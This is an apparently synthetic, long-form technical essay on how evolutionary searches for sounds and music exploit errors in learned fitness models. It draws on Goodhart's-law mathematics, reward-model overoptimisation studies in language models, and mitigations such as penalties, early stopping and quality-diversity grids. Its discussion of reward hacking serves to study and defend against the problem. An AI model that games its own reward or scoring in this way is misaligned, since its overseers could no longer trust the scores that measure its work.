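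Johnson describes a case that supports this view, in which a system evolved images to resemble faces, using a face-recognition program to measure fitness. Many of the images exploited flaws in the program and looked nothing like faces. Johnson finds these conceptually much deeper than images that simply look like faces. If they are the better art, it is not obvious that the search failed.

However, the objection still makes approval the target, and a score can rise when approval does not, as when Spector and Alpern's critics gave high scores to music that did not appeal to its author. A model trained to predict someone's ratings is wrong if that person dislikes the melody it scores highest. The objection does show that a claim of gaming has to specify whose approval counts, for what purpose and at what time.

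The designer can settle much of this by stating a purpose before the search. If the purpose was to make faces, the face program was gamed, and an artist can accept that and still exhibit the images. Stating a purpose doesn't help when it is as open as "something interesting", which almost any result can satisfy. It also doesn't help when the designer's purpose changes for good reasons. Johnson considers human judges' ability to change their preferences during a run an advantage. But an outside observer would find it hard to tell a good change of mind from an excuse for a failed search.

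Agreement among listeners is a check on the designer's own judgement. If most of thirty people in a blind test prefer generation 50 to generation 200, the decline is more than one person's opinion. But the result can depend on who is listening. *SymphonyGen* (2026) asked 32 people, ten of whom had a musical background, to judge a model that composes orchestral music. The general listeners clearly preferred it to the alternatives, while among the trained listeners its lead was smaller and not statistically significant. With only ten trained listeners, the test could easily have missed a real preference, but Lerch and colleagues also report that musical expertise affects aesthetic judgement. They distinguish liking a piece from judging it beautiful or coherent within its style, and warn that inexperienced listeners may confuse the quality of the music with that of the recording. Listeners can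 also share a bias, as the raters behind SongEval apparently did. And if a composer is writing for their own taste, their judgement is the one that matters, even if most other listeners disagree.

The remaining reply is to judge a piece after repeated hearing. A loud opening or a familiar chord change may impress people once and bore them by the tenth time, so lasting approval is better evidence that the piece is good. But familiarity can make people like music more, so repetition may create some of the approval it was meant to test. For a film sound effect that the audience hears once, the first impression is what matters. Repeated hearing also brings back the listening bottleneck, because playing 20 eight-second loops ten times each takes nearly 27 minutes per listener.

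## Why selection finds a fitness model's errors

A search can game a fitness model that is accurate by ordinary standards. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. The model overrates some candidates.
2. The search can reach some of them.
3. Selection keeps a candidate for its high score, whether the sound is good or the model is wrong.
4. Variation then produces more candidates like the ones that selection kept, including the overrated ones.

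Together, the premises imply that overrated candidates become more common as the search goes on. The music doesn't necessarily get worse, because selection also keeps candidates that deserve their scores. Whether it gets better or worse for listeners depends on how the errors are distributed and how strongly the search selects on the score (the optimisation pressure).

### How an accurate model errs

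Audiobox Aesthetics, which supplied part of AutoSynth's reward, is a good test of the first premise because Meta trained it on far more ratings than the early critics had. According to *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*, 158 raters scored about 97,000 clips of speech, sound effects and music, with three ratings per clip. They used a scale of 1 to 10 for production quality, production complexity (how much is going on), enjoyment and usefulness. The model scores a recording in ten-second windows and averages the results.

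On recordings of real music, the model's enjoyment scores correlate at 0.75 with the average human rating. On a set of 500 music clips, 400 of them made by generators, the correlation is 0.66. Meta used no synthetic audio in training and suggests this may have weakened the model's results on generated clips. *CoTTAGE* (2026) found that none of the four scores correlates strongly with people's ratings of the overall quality of generated sound. Part of that mismatch arises because enjoyment and overall quality are different things.

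An imperfect correlation doesn't prove that a model is wrong, because human ratings contain noise that no model could predict. But noise in the ratings can't explain some of the scores that Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025), in *SMART*, obtained when they ran the model on ten-second excerpts:

| Excerpt | Enjoyment | Usefulness | Production quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chopin, Waltz Op. 69 No. 2 | 7.60 | 7.92 | 7.50 |
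| Oscar Peterson, "Someone to Watch Over Me" | 7.48 | 7.76 | 7.70 |
| Mozart, Piano Sonata No. 16 | 6.95 | 7.33 | 6.71 |
| John Cage, Sonata for Prepared Piano No. 1 | 5.96 | 7.80 | 7.75 |
| Silence | 3.24 | 6.45 | 6.74 |
| White noise | 2.37 | 4.65 | 4.79 |

Silence scores slightly higher than the Mozart recording for production quality. That score is defensible because silence has no technical faults, but its usefulness score of 6.45 is harder to justify. A search that maximised either score could raise it considerably by removing sound.

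The model also cannot detect sound above 8,000 hertz, because it first converts all audio to 16,000 samples per second. Many people can hear a whistle at 10,000 hertz, but it would have almost no effect on the score. If a mutation added such a whistle, selection would neither favour nor remove it.

### Whether the search can reach the errors

A search may be unable to reach a model's worst errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used a method designed for attacking language models to look for text that a reward model (the language-model counterpart of a fitness model) would score far too highly. After 1,000 rounds, their best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. A normal language model had practically no chance of writing the high-scoring text.

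This is only weak evidence that no larger errors exist, since one attack covers a tiny part of all possible texts. It does show that the second premise needs checking for each combination of model and encoding. In Nguyen and colleagues' image experiments, the same classifier was much easier to fool with images encoded as pattern-producing networks than with images encoded as separate pixels.

### Keeping the best of n candidates

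The claim that selection keeps errors is true but incomplete, because high quality raises the score too. A calculation for the regressional variant of Goodhart's law shows how selection divides its effect between the two. In that variant, the score is

S = Q + E

where Q is a candidate's true quality and E is the model's error. Suppose that Q and E are independent and that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A program draws n candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

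The variances of independent quantities add, so S has variance 2 and standard deviation √2. The largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.85 for n = 10,000. Multiplying these by √2 gives the winner's expected score, about 3.55 for n = 100 and 5.45 for n = 10,000.

Because quality and error vary equally, each makes up half of the winning score on average. With 100 candidates, the winner's expected quality and expected overestimate are both about 1.8. With 10,000, both are about 2.7.

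The larger search finds a better sound, but the score also overestimates its quality by more, so a designer who trusts the score will be more disappointed. The improvement is also small for the amount of extra searching, since a hundred times as many candidates raise the expected quality by less than one standard deviation.

If the error is larger or smaller than the variation in quality, the winning score divides in proportion to the variances:

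expected quality = S × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E))

For example, a fifth of the winning score comes from true quality if the errors have twice the standard deviation of quality, and four fifths does if they have half. Gao, Schulman and Hilton derive this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that errors of this kind alone cannot make true quality fall as the score rises.

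In the 50–50 case, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71, between the two figures for Audiobox Aesthetics. For other correlations, the winner's expected quality is the correlation times the average largest draw. LAION-CLAP's scores have a rank correlation of about 0.28 with listeners' ratings, which would give an expected quality of about 1.1 with 10,000 candidates. A listener who always recognised the best sound would do slightly better with only five. This shows how little a large search can achieve with a weak score, although the comparison probably underrates the model because the ratings were noisy and covered many different prompts.

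Quality and error may also depend on each other. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the normal case to cover this. If quality varies more than error, quality still rises with the score without limit, even though the correlation between the two shrinks towards zero among the top candidates. They call this outcome "benign". The score would then be a poor way to choose between ten finalists, even if all ten were much better than average.

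When quality and error are jointly normal, average quality is a linear function of the score. It can fall as the score rises only if it already did so among ordinary candidates. So if a search first improves the music and later makes it worse, the error must be of some other kind.

### When a few errors are enormous

A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values, though still rare, are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose quality is normally distributed as before, but the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² for any x above 1. One candidate in 100 then has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. The table compares the winner's expected quality under the two kinds of error. The heavy-tailed figures are approximate.

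| Candidates | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed error, the larger search gives the worse result. The winner among 10,000 candidates typically scores well above 100, and almost all of that score is error, because no candidate's quality is close to 100. The winner is in effect a random candidate that the model greatly overrated.

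Kwa and colleagues proved the general result. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of candidates above a score threshold falls back to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without limit.

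Heavy-tailed, independent error can cancel the benefit of selection, but it doesn't make the result worse than a random candidate. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi built an example of the strong form by making the largest errors fall mostly on the worst candidates, so that quality falls towards its minimum as the score rises. A fitness model might behave like this if it were roughly right about most sounds but greatly overrated certain kinds of harsh noise.

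Real fitness models probably don't have such tails. When Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two language reward models, most of their samples looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous. Many of the scores used for sound also have a ceiling. A classifier's confidence and a CLAP similarity cannot exceed 1, so no sound can be overrated by 100 points.

A maximum score limits how large an error can be, but the model can still rank sounds wrongly. If it gives the best real banjo sound a confidence of 0.95 and a metallic buzz 0.99, selection keeps the buzz.

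Light-tailed errors can also remove the benefit of selection if their size depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the model is exactly right about very good and very bad candidates, but its errors on candidates within one standard deviation of average are normal with a standard deviation of 2. About one candidate in 200 is then mediocre but scores above 5, while only one in 3.5 million has a quality above 5, so the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre candidates. A model trained on celebrated recordings and deliberately ugly ones might have this weakness, since it would have seen few examples from the middle.

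### What repeated selection adds

Keeping the best of n candidates is a single round of selection. The candidates are independent, so finding one overrated sound doesn't make the next one easier to find. In evolution, each generation starts from the previous winners, so errors can accumulate.

Suppose that 20 details of a sound each raise the score slightly without improving the sound, and that a random sound has each detail with a probability of one half. Drawing sounds at random would take about a million attempts on average to find one with all 20. An evolutionary search could start from a sound with ten of the details, change one randomly chosen detail at a time, and keep only the changes that raise the score. It would need about 59 attempts on average.

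The same calculation applies to 20 details that really do improve the sound, so this example alone doesn't explain why a search would end up worse off. The extremal variant of Goodhart's law also helps explain it. After hundreds of generations, the candidates may resemble none of the model's training examples, and its scores become less reliable.

The fourth premise may not always hold, because the offspring of an overrated sound may not be overrated. If the high score depends on an exact combination of settings, most mutations will break it, much as the offspring of well-liked DarwinTunes loops lost what people had liked. But an algorithm that retains its highest-scoring candidates will keep the overrated parent, which can block better sounds with lower scores. If the score changes gradually with the settings, many of the offspring will inherit the error, and some will have a larger one.

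Scoring the candidates again doesn't help, because a fixed model repeats the same mistake every time it scores the same sound. A tired mentor's mistakes partly cancel out, since the mentor may press the wrong key for a measure in one generation and the right one in the next.

### False optima

Engineers met this problem when they used approximate models in place of simulations, some of which took more than ten hours per design. *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin, 2005) concludes that a search guided only by an approximate model will very likely converge to a false optimum, which is a peak in the model's score that is not a peak in true fitness.

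A small invented example shows how this can happen to a model that fits its training data perfectly. Listeners rate four versions of a synthesizer note, which differ only in brightness, from 0 to 10:

| Brightness | Listeners' rating | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.8 | not rated | 7.5 |
| 1.0 | not rated | 17.5 |

The model is a cubic curve through the four ratings. It has a sensible peak of about 7 near a brightness of 0.3, but it turns upwards just past the last rated note and reaches 17.5 at full brightness. Even if scores were capped at 10, full brightness would still tie for the highest. A search that started at the sensible peak and made only tiny changes might stay there, but a single mutation from 0.3 to 0.8 would be enough to start it moving towards the false peak at full brightness.

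With one setting, a designer can plot the curve and see the problem. With 78 settings, a synthesizer's candidates can leave the training data in far more directions, too many to plot. Jin adds that a false optimum harms a global search more than lower overall accuracy does. A model with modest errors everywhere may still lead the search to the right region.

Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) tested this on two benchmark problems and found that evolution converged to the wrong place when the approximate model had false optima. On a benchmark, researchers can compare the result with the true function. GP-Music had no such comparison during its automatic runs, and Jin lists it among the systems that relied entirely on the model once the search had begun. GP-Music was therefore exposed to the risk of reaching a false optimum, though this doesn't show that it did.

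### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means continuing a search after higher proxy scores stop improving the target. The most detailed measurements come from work on language models. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges to avoid the cost of human ratings. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then selected answers by proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

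The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n selection, the gold score followed the formula

gain = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The distance d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would ordinarily write. It is the square root of log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm, so it grows very slowly: from 1.9 for 100 candidates to 2.9 for 10,000. The researchers fitted the formula to searches of up to 1,000 candidates and then confirmed its prediction with 60,000.

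With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 candidates and falls to 1.16 with 60,000. Most of the extra search here is wasted but does little harm. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy models and more training data generally gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their proxies were hardly better than chance. They attribute the downturn mainly to answers leaving the range of the proxy's training data, because independent normal error could not have produced it.

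*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found over-optimisation in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length, which suggests that a small fitness model may be especially easy to game with crude output.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the amount of training data limits the result. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used them to select from up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any point. That peak grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about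 40 per cent.

Their theory also suggests that the number of candidates worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant training comparisons. Ten times as many training comparisons would justify a search about ten times as large, but the theory doesn't give a sound designer an initial search size.

Both best-of-n studies used a model as the judge, so they measure how far a proxy departs from another model rather than from people. The distance d also doesn't apply to evolution. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they warn against using distance to compare different methods. These curves therefore make a peak plausible for evolved sounds, but they aren't enough to predict the generation at which it would occur.

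There is less evidence from audio. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025), a review, presumes that reward hacking affects all modern systems of this kind but notes that researchers seldom mention it explicitly. *SCORE* (2025) selected generated sounds by their Audiobox production quality. All four Audiobox scores rose by about 10 per cent, and the CLAP score, which measures how well sounds match their descriptions, rose by 3 per cent. But a separate measure of that match was lower than it had been without selection. Because the two measures disagree, it is unclear whether listeners would have noticed a worse match.

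In notated music too, optimising for one quality can reduce another. When *SymphonyGen* rewarded a model for clearer harmony, dissonance fell by nearly half, but a measure that apparently counts the instrumental tracks in use dropped substantially. Using fewer instruments is an easy way to avoid clashes, but someone composing for an orchestra is unlikely to want that.

### A piano model tuned for enjoyment

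*SMART* is the closest musical counterpart to the language-model experiments. Jonason and colleagues first trained a small network on a large collection of piano music in MIDI, which records notes rather than audio. They then used reinforcement learning, the kind of training used for AutoSynth, to raise the enjoyment score that Audiobox Aesthetics gave the network's music. In each of 200 rounds, the network generated 64 short pieces, a sampled piano played them, and Audiobox Aesthetics scored the first ten seconds of each. A penalty discouraged the network from departing too far from its original behaviour.

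The enjoyment score and the other three Audiobox ratings all rose. In a blind listening test, 14 people from a computer science department each rated up to 30 excerpts from 1 to 10. The average rose from about 4.1 before the training to 5.3 after it, a statistically significant increase of 1.22 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.61 to 1.83). This is good evidence that moderate optimisation on a learned score can improve music for listeners, at least for this small group.

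Some of the original network's pieces had very few notes, long pauses or no changes in loudness, and a few were silent. After training, the pieces had more notes, fewer pauses and a wider range of pitch and loudness. Much of the gain may therefore have come from fixing obvious faults, where even a rough score guides the search well.

In the table of excerpts, the tuned network's pieces often scored higher than the real performances. Jonason and colleagues take this as a sign of the model's limits, not as evidence that the pieces were better than Chopin or Peterson. Cherep and colleagues drew a similar conclusion when CTAG's sounds outscored real recordings.

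They then trained for 1,000 rounds instead of 200, and in one version also removed the penalty. The enjoyment scores rose further, but the pieces became much more alike. An average of 1,000 pieces still showed clear patterns in which notes occurred at which moments, whereas more varied pieces would have blurred them. The reward didn't discourage this similarity because Audiobox Aesthetics scores each piece by itself.

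The listening test did not include these more heavily optimised versions. The experiment shows that 200 rounds improved listeners' ratings and that further training reduced variety, but not whether people would have enjoyed a single piece from the longer runs less. It therefore did not test for the fall in quality seen in language models.

Reinforcement learning rewards a network for a higher average score over many pieces, so an error in the fitness model helps only if the network can exploit it repeatedly. Evolution searching for a single sound can succeed by finding one overrated candidate, so it is probably more exposed to rare, large errors.

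The piano network also started from what it had learned from human music, and the penalty kept it close to that. A search that starts from random synthesizer settings has neither advantage, unless the designer builds a similar restriction into the encoding. But a designer can discard a bad evolved sound and keep the synthesizer, while a network that has lost its variety will produce similar pieces for everyone who uses it.

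## Restricting and diversifying the search

A designer who cannot correct a fitness model's errors can try to keep the search away from them. The designer can also make the search return many different sounds, in the hope that any one error spoils only some of them.

Keeping a search near familiar sounds can prevent strange results, but not ordinary-sounding ones that exploit a shortcut in the fitness model. Sturm's dance classifier relied on tempo, for example, and a search could exploit that without leaving the range of ordinary dance music. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) makes a similar distinction for image generators, between images that exploit a shortcut but still look ordinary and images unlike anything the generator would normally produce.

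### Encodings that mostly yield usable sounds

The simplest restriction is an encoding that cannot represent certain bad candidates. GenJam's scales rule out notes that clash with the harmony, so its solos would not contain them even if the fitness model were very poor.

The Oslo system is less strict. Pattern-producing networks can combine many mathematical functions, but Jónsson and colleagues allowed only four waveforms common in synthesizers, hoping for more coherent sounds. The audio-processing graph had made the sounds more appealing to the researchers, and within it evolution made heavy use of two units they had built specially, one for wavetable synthesis and one for additive synthesis. They suggest that other established synthesis techniques may be worth adding too.

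But a well-structured encoding can also make the fitness model easier to game, as pattern-producing networks did in Nguyen and colleagues' image experiments. An encoding protects against the model's errors only if it excludes the candidates that the model overrates. It also excludes some good candidates. Jónsson and colleagues compare their generator to evolved walking robots, which don't usually evolve the ability to fly.

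A designer can also leave the encoding open and start the search from good material. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) tested this with short opinion pieces and stories. It used MAP-Elites, with one language model writing variations and another scoring them. Some runs started from three hand-written examples and others from scratch. On average, people rated the texts from the runs with examples at 3.9 out of 5 and the others at 2.2. The automatic score showed no clear difference, which suggests the runs from scratch had gamed it. The evidence is limited because people read only five texts from each run.

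A search for sounds could start from presets that people made. Starting from the results of earlier searches, as Jo and Choi did with CTAG, is riskier because those sounds were selected using the same score and may reflect its errors.

AutoSynth restricts variation instead. When its network writes trial programs, Wu and colleagues let it replace its top-ranked choice only with alternatives that it scores as plausible. Because the network learned from variations on factory presets, most trial programs probably stay close to patches that a person might make. The search rarely tries unusual combinations of settings, even if some would sound good.

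### Searching inside a trained generator

A generator that has learned from recordings restricts the search more tightly, because it turns most latent vectors into something like its training data. *LVNS-RAVE* (Guo, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2024) evolved sounds with one such generator, a neural network called RAVE that compresses audio into latent vectors and turns them back into sound. Each candidate is a sequence of 64 vectors, one for each short stretch of audio. A child takes the beginning of its sequence from one parent and the rest from another, and a mutation adds noise to one vector.

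Guo and colleagues select sounds only for novelty, without scoring quality, and rely on RAVE to make them realistic. Another network, VGGish, converts each sound into 128 numbers, and a sound's novelty is its average distance from its 50 nearest neighbours, measured on those numbers. In the basic version, the program starts each generation with 50 sounds, breeds 30 more, and keeps the 50 most novel of the 80.

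Guo and colleagues tried RAVE models trained on vintage music, on a drum called the darbouka, and on speech. Average novelty rose with all three over 100 generations. In a longer run with the speech model, novelty rose more slowly after the first 100 generations but was still rising after 300. These were single runs without a listening test, so they show that the sounds became more different as represented by VGGish, but not whether they stayed good.

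There is reason to doubt that they did. The latent vectors spread beyond the range of the original recordings, where RAVE has had less training and may produce faults. Selection for novelty rewards this spread. VGGish's distances are also a learned score that the search maximises, so a sound could count as novel because of a glitch or an inaudible difference.

Using a generator that produces realistic outputs doesn't prevent gaming, as the work that introduced the method showed. In 2018 Philip Bontrager and colleagues evolved the latent vectors of a fingerprint generator to match as many fingerprints as possible. The results still looked like fingerprints, but each could pass for those of many different people.

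The noise-optimisation paper explains how a search can leave the range a generator was trained on without any single number looking unusual. Many generators start from a long list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. A list of 1,280 such numbers, as many as in the largest RAVE sequences, has a length (the square root of the sum of the squares) of about 36, and almost never below 30. A list of all zeros has a length of 0, even though zero is the most likely value for each number. Such a list would almost never have appeared in training, so the generator's output may be badly wrong.

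In one of the paper's examples, the search adjusted the random numbers used to generate a picture of a black duck, with the aim of making the picture brighter. After 50 steps the duck was white. The paper's remedy is to penalize lists of numbers that the generator would be very unlikely to draw at random.

*MIRA* (2025) objects that staying close in the space of random numbers doesn't keep the images close, since tiny changes to the numbers can produce a very different image, so it restricts the images themselves. The equivalent for sound would be to compare the rendered audio with familiar recordings. This is a more direct check, but it penalizes any sound unlike the recordings, including good new ones.

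Searching inside a generator can still limit the damage from a poor score. In *SCORE*, selecting for production quality lowered text match, which was measured separately, only from 90.05 to 89.49 per cent, about as much as it varied between runs. The sounds also became statistically more similar to real recordings. However, this was a single round of selection, which applies much less pressure than thousands of generations.

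### Penalties for leaving familiar data

A penalty discourages unfamiliar sounds without forbidding them:

fitness = S − λD

Here S is the proxy score, D is the candidate's distance from familiar data, and λ sets how much that distance lowers the score. Suppose a metallic buzz scores 0.99 as a banjo and a real banjo sound scores 0.95. If their distances are 0.5 and 0.1 and λ is 0.2, the buzz's adjusted score is 0.89 and the banjo's is 0.93, so selection keeps the banjo. But a beautiful new sound at a distance of 0.5 would lose as much as the buzz.

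Researchers who train generators often penalize distance from a frozen copy of the original network. *VoxAudio* (2026), for example, uses such a penalty while training an audio generator on CLAP and Audiobox scores. Most evidence on how well these penalties work comes from images.

*PRDP* (2024) trained an image generator using a beauty score that doesn't depend on the prompt. An older training method without a penalty eventually produced similar images for all 45 animal names in the test. PRDP's method, which includes a penalty, kept the images matched to their prompts.

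*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), however, found that a penalty slowed the rise in the score, but that runs with and without one showed similar gaming once they reached similar scores. The two findings are compatible if the penalty mainly delays gaming, because a comparison after equal amounts of training would then show less gaming in the penalised run. A delay is still useful to a designer who stops training in time, and the paper calls early stopping "an important practical safeguard".

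### Early stopping and validity rules

Early stopping ends the search before over-optimisation does much harm. In *Inference-time Scaling for Diffusion-based Audio Super-resolution*, Jin, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a generator to restore the missing high frequencies of recordings. For each speech recording, they generated up to 120 versions and kept the one that a model scored highest. When the model scored audio quality or similarity to the speaker's voice, generating more than about 8 to 16 versions either did not further reduce a speech recogniser's errors or increased them.

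The harm was small compared with the overall benefit. For the recordings with the least high-frequency sound, choosing the best of 120 by audio quality reduced the error rate from 26.3 per cent to 14.4. Jin and colleagues also tried a local search that repeatedly made small changes to the best random numbers found so far. It raised the quality score less. It also gave slightly more errors on these recordings (15.6 per cent), but slightly fewer on recordings that started with more high frequencies (11.6 per cent against 12.3). Staying near the starting point seems to help more when the starting point is already good.

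The proxy score can't show when to stop. Speech can be checked against transcripts, but checking a search for a banjo sound takes a listener or another held-out evaluator. Jónsson and colleagues in Oslo stored the whole history of each run in Git, a tool programmers use to track changes, so a designer can recover the elites from any generation. Listening to them would be fairly easy, because each class has an average of 34 successive elites, each half a second long. A designer could hear one class's history in about 17 seconds and choose a different stopping point for every class.

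Stopping the whole run early loses more novelty, because the main Oslo runs were still finding new elites near the end, and even low-scoring elites can lead to better sounds in other classes.

A hard validity rule discards a candidate whatever its score. A minimum loudness, for example, would keep a search from exploiting the generous scores that Audiobox Aesthetics gives to silence. But if quieter sounds still score higher, the search may settle on something barely loud enough to pass. Each rule covers only a fault that the designer anticipated. It can also reject sounds that are not faulty, as a ban on distortion would reject a deliberately distorted bass.

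There is little direct evidence on how much such rules help in music. Spector and Alpern succeeded with a hybrid of rules and a network, which is encouraging but only one small example.

### Whether variety prevents gaming

Searching only for the highest score does nothing to preserve variety. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that an unrestricted generator trained to maximise its average score will produce only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. SMART's piano pieces became more alike under similar pressure to score highly. MAP-Elites preserves variety by keeping the highest-scoring sound in each cell, but that sound can be one that the fitness model overrates.

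A grid can at least weaken the optimisation pressure. If 300,000 candidates spread evenly over 5,000 cells and each competes in only one, the elite in each cell has beaten about 60 direct rivals. The real pressure is higher, because an elite also inherits what its ancestors gained in other cells. The main YAMNet runs didn't weaken the pressure in this way, because every sound competed in all 521 cells.

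The main advantage of variety is that a listener can choose among the elites. This helps most when the model makes different mistakes in different cells. Suppose each of ten elites has a 60 per cent chance of being bad. If those chances are independent, all ten will be bad only 0.6 per cent of the time. But if a single flaw in the model determines whether they are all bad or all good, the chance of having nothing usable stays at 60 per cent.

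*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* gives an example of a search that exploited a flaw in its scoring even though it was designed to keep varied results. One version of the system scored each text by how close its vector was to that of a sentence describing the topic, much as a CLAP search scores a sound. The grid ran from negative to positive opinions about eating vegetables. Repeating the topic raised a text's score even if the text wasn't a good opinion piece, so the highest-scoring texts ended up very similar to the description. Readers' average ratings were between 1.3 and 2.3 out of 5, depending on the set-up.

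When a language model judged the texts instead, readers' ratings in the same set-ups were higher, from 1.7 to 4.3. Across the study, readers' ratings generally rose with the language model's scores, but among the highest-scoring texts they were unrelated to those scores. MAP-Elites selects for the highest-scoring texts in every cell.

A learned model can also exaggerate variety if it predicts which cell a candidate belongs in. *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding* (2021) built an archive of card-game decks from a model's predictions. When the researchers played the decks in the real game, only 44 per cent of the elites kept a place in the archive rebuilt from the results. The others presumably landed in cells where another deck scored higher.

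In *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (2022), 0.06 per cent of evolved mazes and 2.0 per cent of Mario levels belonged in exactly the predicted cell, though more were close to it. A program that measures the rendered sound directly avoids this prediction error, but two sounds with different measurements can still sound alike.

### Separating variety from quality

The YAMNet system used one classifier for both the cells and the scores. Jónsson and colleagues separated the two in their December 2025 study. They evolved four-second sounds on a grid of 100 by 100 cells and compared several ways of placing sounds on it.

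The hand-picked version used two measurements, spectral slope (how steeply the energy changes towards high frequencies) and spectral rolloff (the frequency below which most of the energy lies). The automatic versions started from 96 numbers that summarise the shape of the spectrum and how it changes over time. Principal component analysis reduced these to the two combinations along which the sounds varied most. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, learned two coordinates from the same numbers.

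The researchers either trained each automatic method once or retrained it on the current elites after 50, 150, 300, 500 and 750 generations, and at growing intervals after that. Retraining moves the elites to new cells, where some are replaced by others. A new elite cannot be replaced for ten generations unless a challenger is at least 10 per cent fitter.

In most settings, fitness was a sound's similarity to one arbitrarily chosen note from NSynth, a collection of about 290,000 recorded notes. Other settings compared each sound with its nearest neighbour in the collection or its 15 nearest, or used no recording. Diversity is the average distance between the spectral features of all pairs of elites. Each setting had five runs of 300,000 evaluations, and each run took about 48 hours on 30 processor cores.

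| Setting | Cells filled | Diversity | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked features | 88.6% | 0.148 | 0.662 |
| Principal components, trained once | 75.2% | 0.512 | 0.570 |
| Principal components, retrained | 44.4% | 0.514 | 0.425 |
| Autoencoder, trained once | 63.6% | 0.297 | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder, retrained | 39.9% | 0.343 | 0.437 |
| Nearest reference note* | 48.2% | 0.791 | 0.597 |
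| 15 nearest reference notes* | 49.7% | 0.801 | 0.436 |
| No reference note* | 44.5% | 0.508 | 0.464 |

\* with retrained principal components

The hand-picked features gave the highest fitness and the fullest grid, but the sounds were the least diverse and noticeably noisy. The search may have gamed the fitness measure, which scored only spectral similarity to one note, because a noisy sound can resemble that note in its broad spectral shape. The study had no formal listening test, so the evidence for the noise is the researchers' own impression.

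High fitness also goes with low diversity because elites that all closely resemble the same note must resemble one another. The hand-picked grid fixed only slope and rolloff, so the search could apparently fill it while keeping much else close to the reference. Comparing each sound with its nearest neighbour in a large collection removes the pull towards a single note, which probably explains why diversity rose to about 0.80. The single-note quality measure was therefore limiting variety, even though it was separate from the grid.

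The fuller grid doesn't explain the higher mean fitness, because the mean must leave out at least some of the empty cells, and presumably all of them. No sound can score above 1, so if empty cells counted as zero, the mean could not exceed the share of cells filled. With the nearest reference note, the mean was 0.597 although only 48.2 per cent of the cells were filled. The fitness figures also can't be compared across quality measures. A sound is always at least as similar to its nearest neighbour as to the average of its 15 nearest, so the drop from 0.597 to 0.436 doesn't show that the sounds got worse.

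The diversity figures probably favour the automatic methods, which spread sounds out using the same kind of spectral features that the diversity measure uses. The result is reversed on the hand-picked grid. When Jónsson and colleagues placed the sounds from the once-trained principal components on that grid, the sounds filled only 22.85 per cent of the cells, against 88.18 per cent for the search that had used the grid from the start. The study also tested just one hand-picked pair of features, which the group chose because they varied widely in NSynth and overlapped little with others, so another pair might have done better.

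Retraining the principal components reduced coverage and fitness without increasing diversity. However, it kept elites changing and moving between cells, which may help a longer search avoid getting stuck. The autoencoders produced less variety than principal components, but the researchers heard less noise in the sounds and found them less challenging. A designer who chose a setting only for its high diversity could therefore end up with a less pleasant collection.

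Even a good collection would take a long time to hear. The hand-picked runs filled about 8,860 cells with four-second sounds, which add up to nearly ten hours, so listening becomes the bottleneck again unless the designer listens to only a sample.

### A quality score without reference sounds

Comparing sounds with recordings favours what already exists. To avoid this, Jónsson and colleagues also tried a score that looks for six technical faults: clicks, gaps, clipping, noise bursts, saturation, and a waveform that is off-centre. The score is

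[(1 − P₁) + (1 − P₂) + … + (1 − P₆) + C] / 7

where each P is the rate at which one fault occurs and C is the share of the file's size that a compression program can remove. Regular signals compress well and random noise compresses badly, so C is meant to reward structure.

Diversity was 0.508, about the same as with a single reference note. The researchers describe the high-scoring sounds as varied and potentially useful, but they again did not run a listening test.

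A search could game this score in several ways. A plain tone that repeats exactly compresses better than a natural note that changes subtly over time. Because all seven parts have equal weight, a sound that clips constantly but has no other fault loses only a seventh of the maximum score, whereas a hard rule against clipping would reject it.

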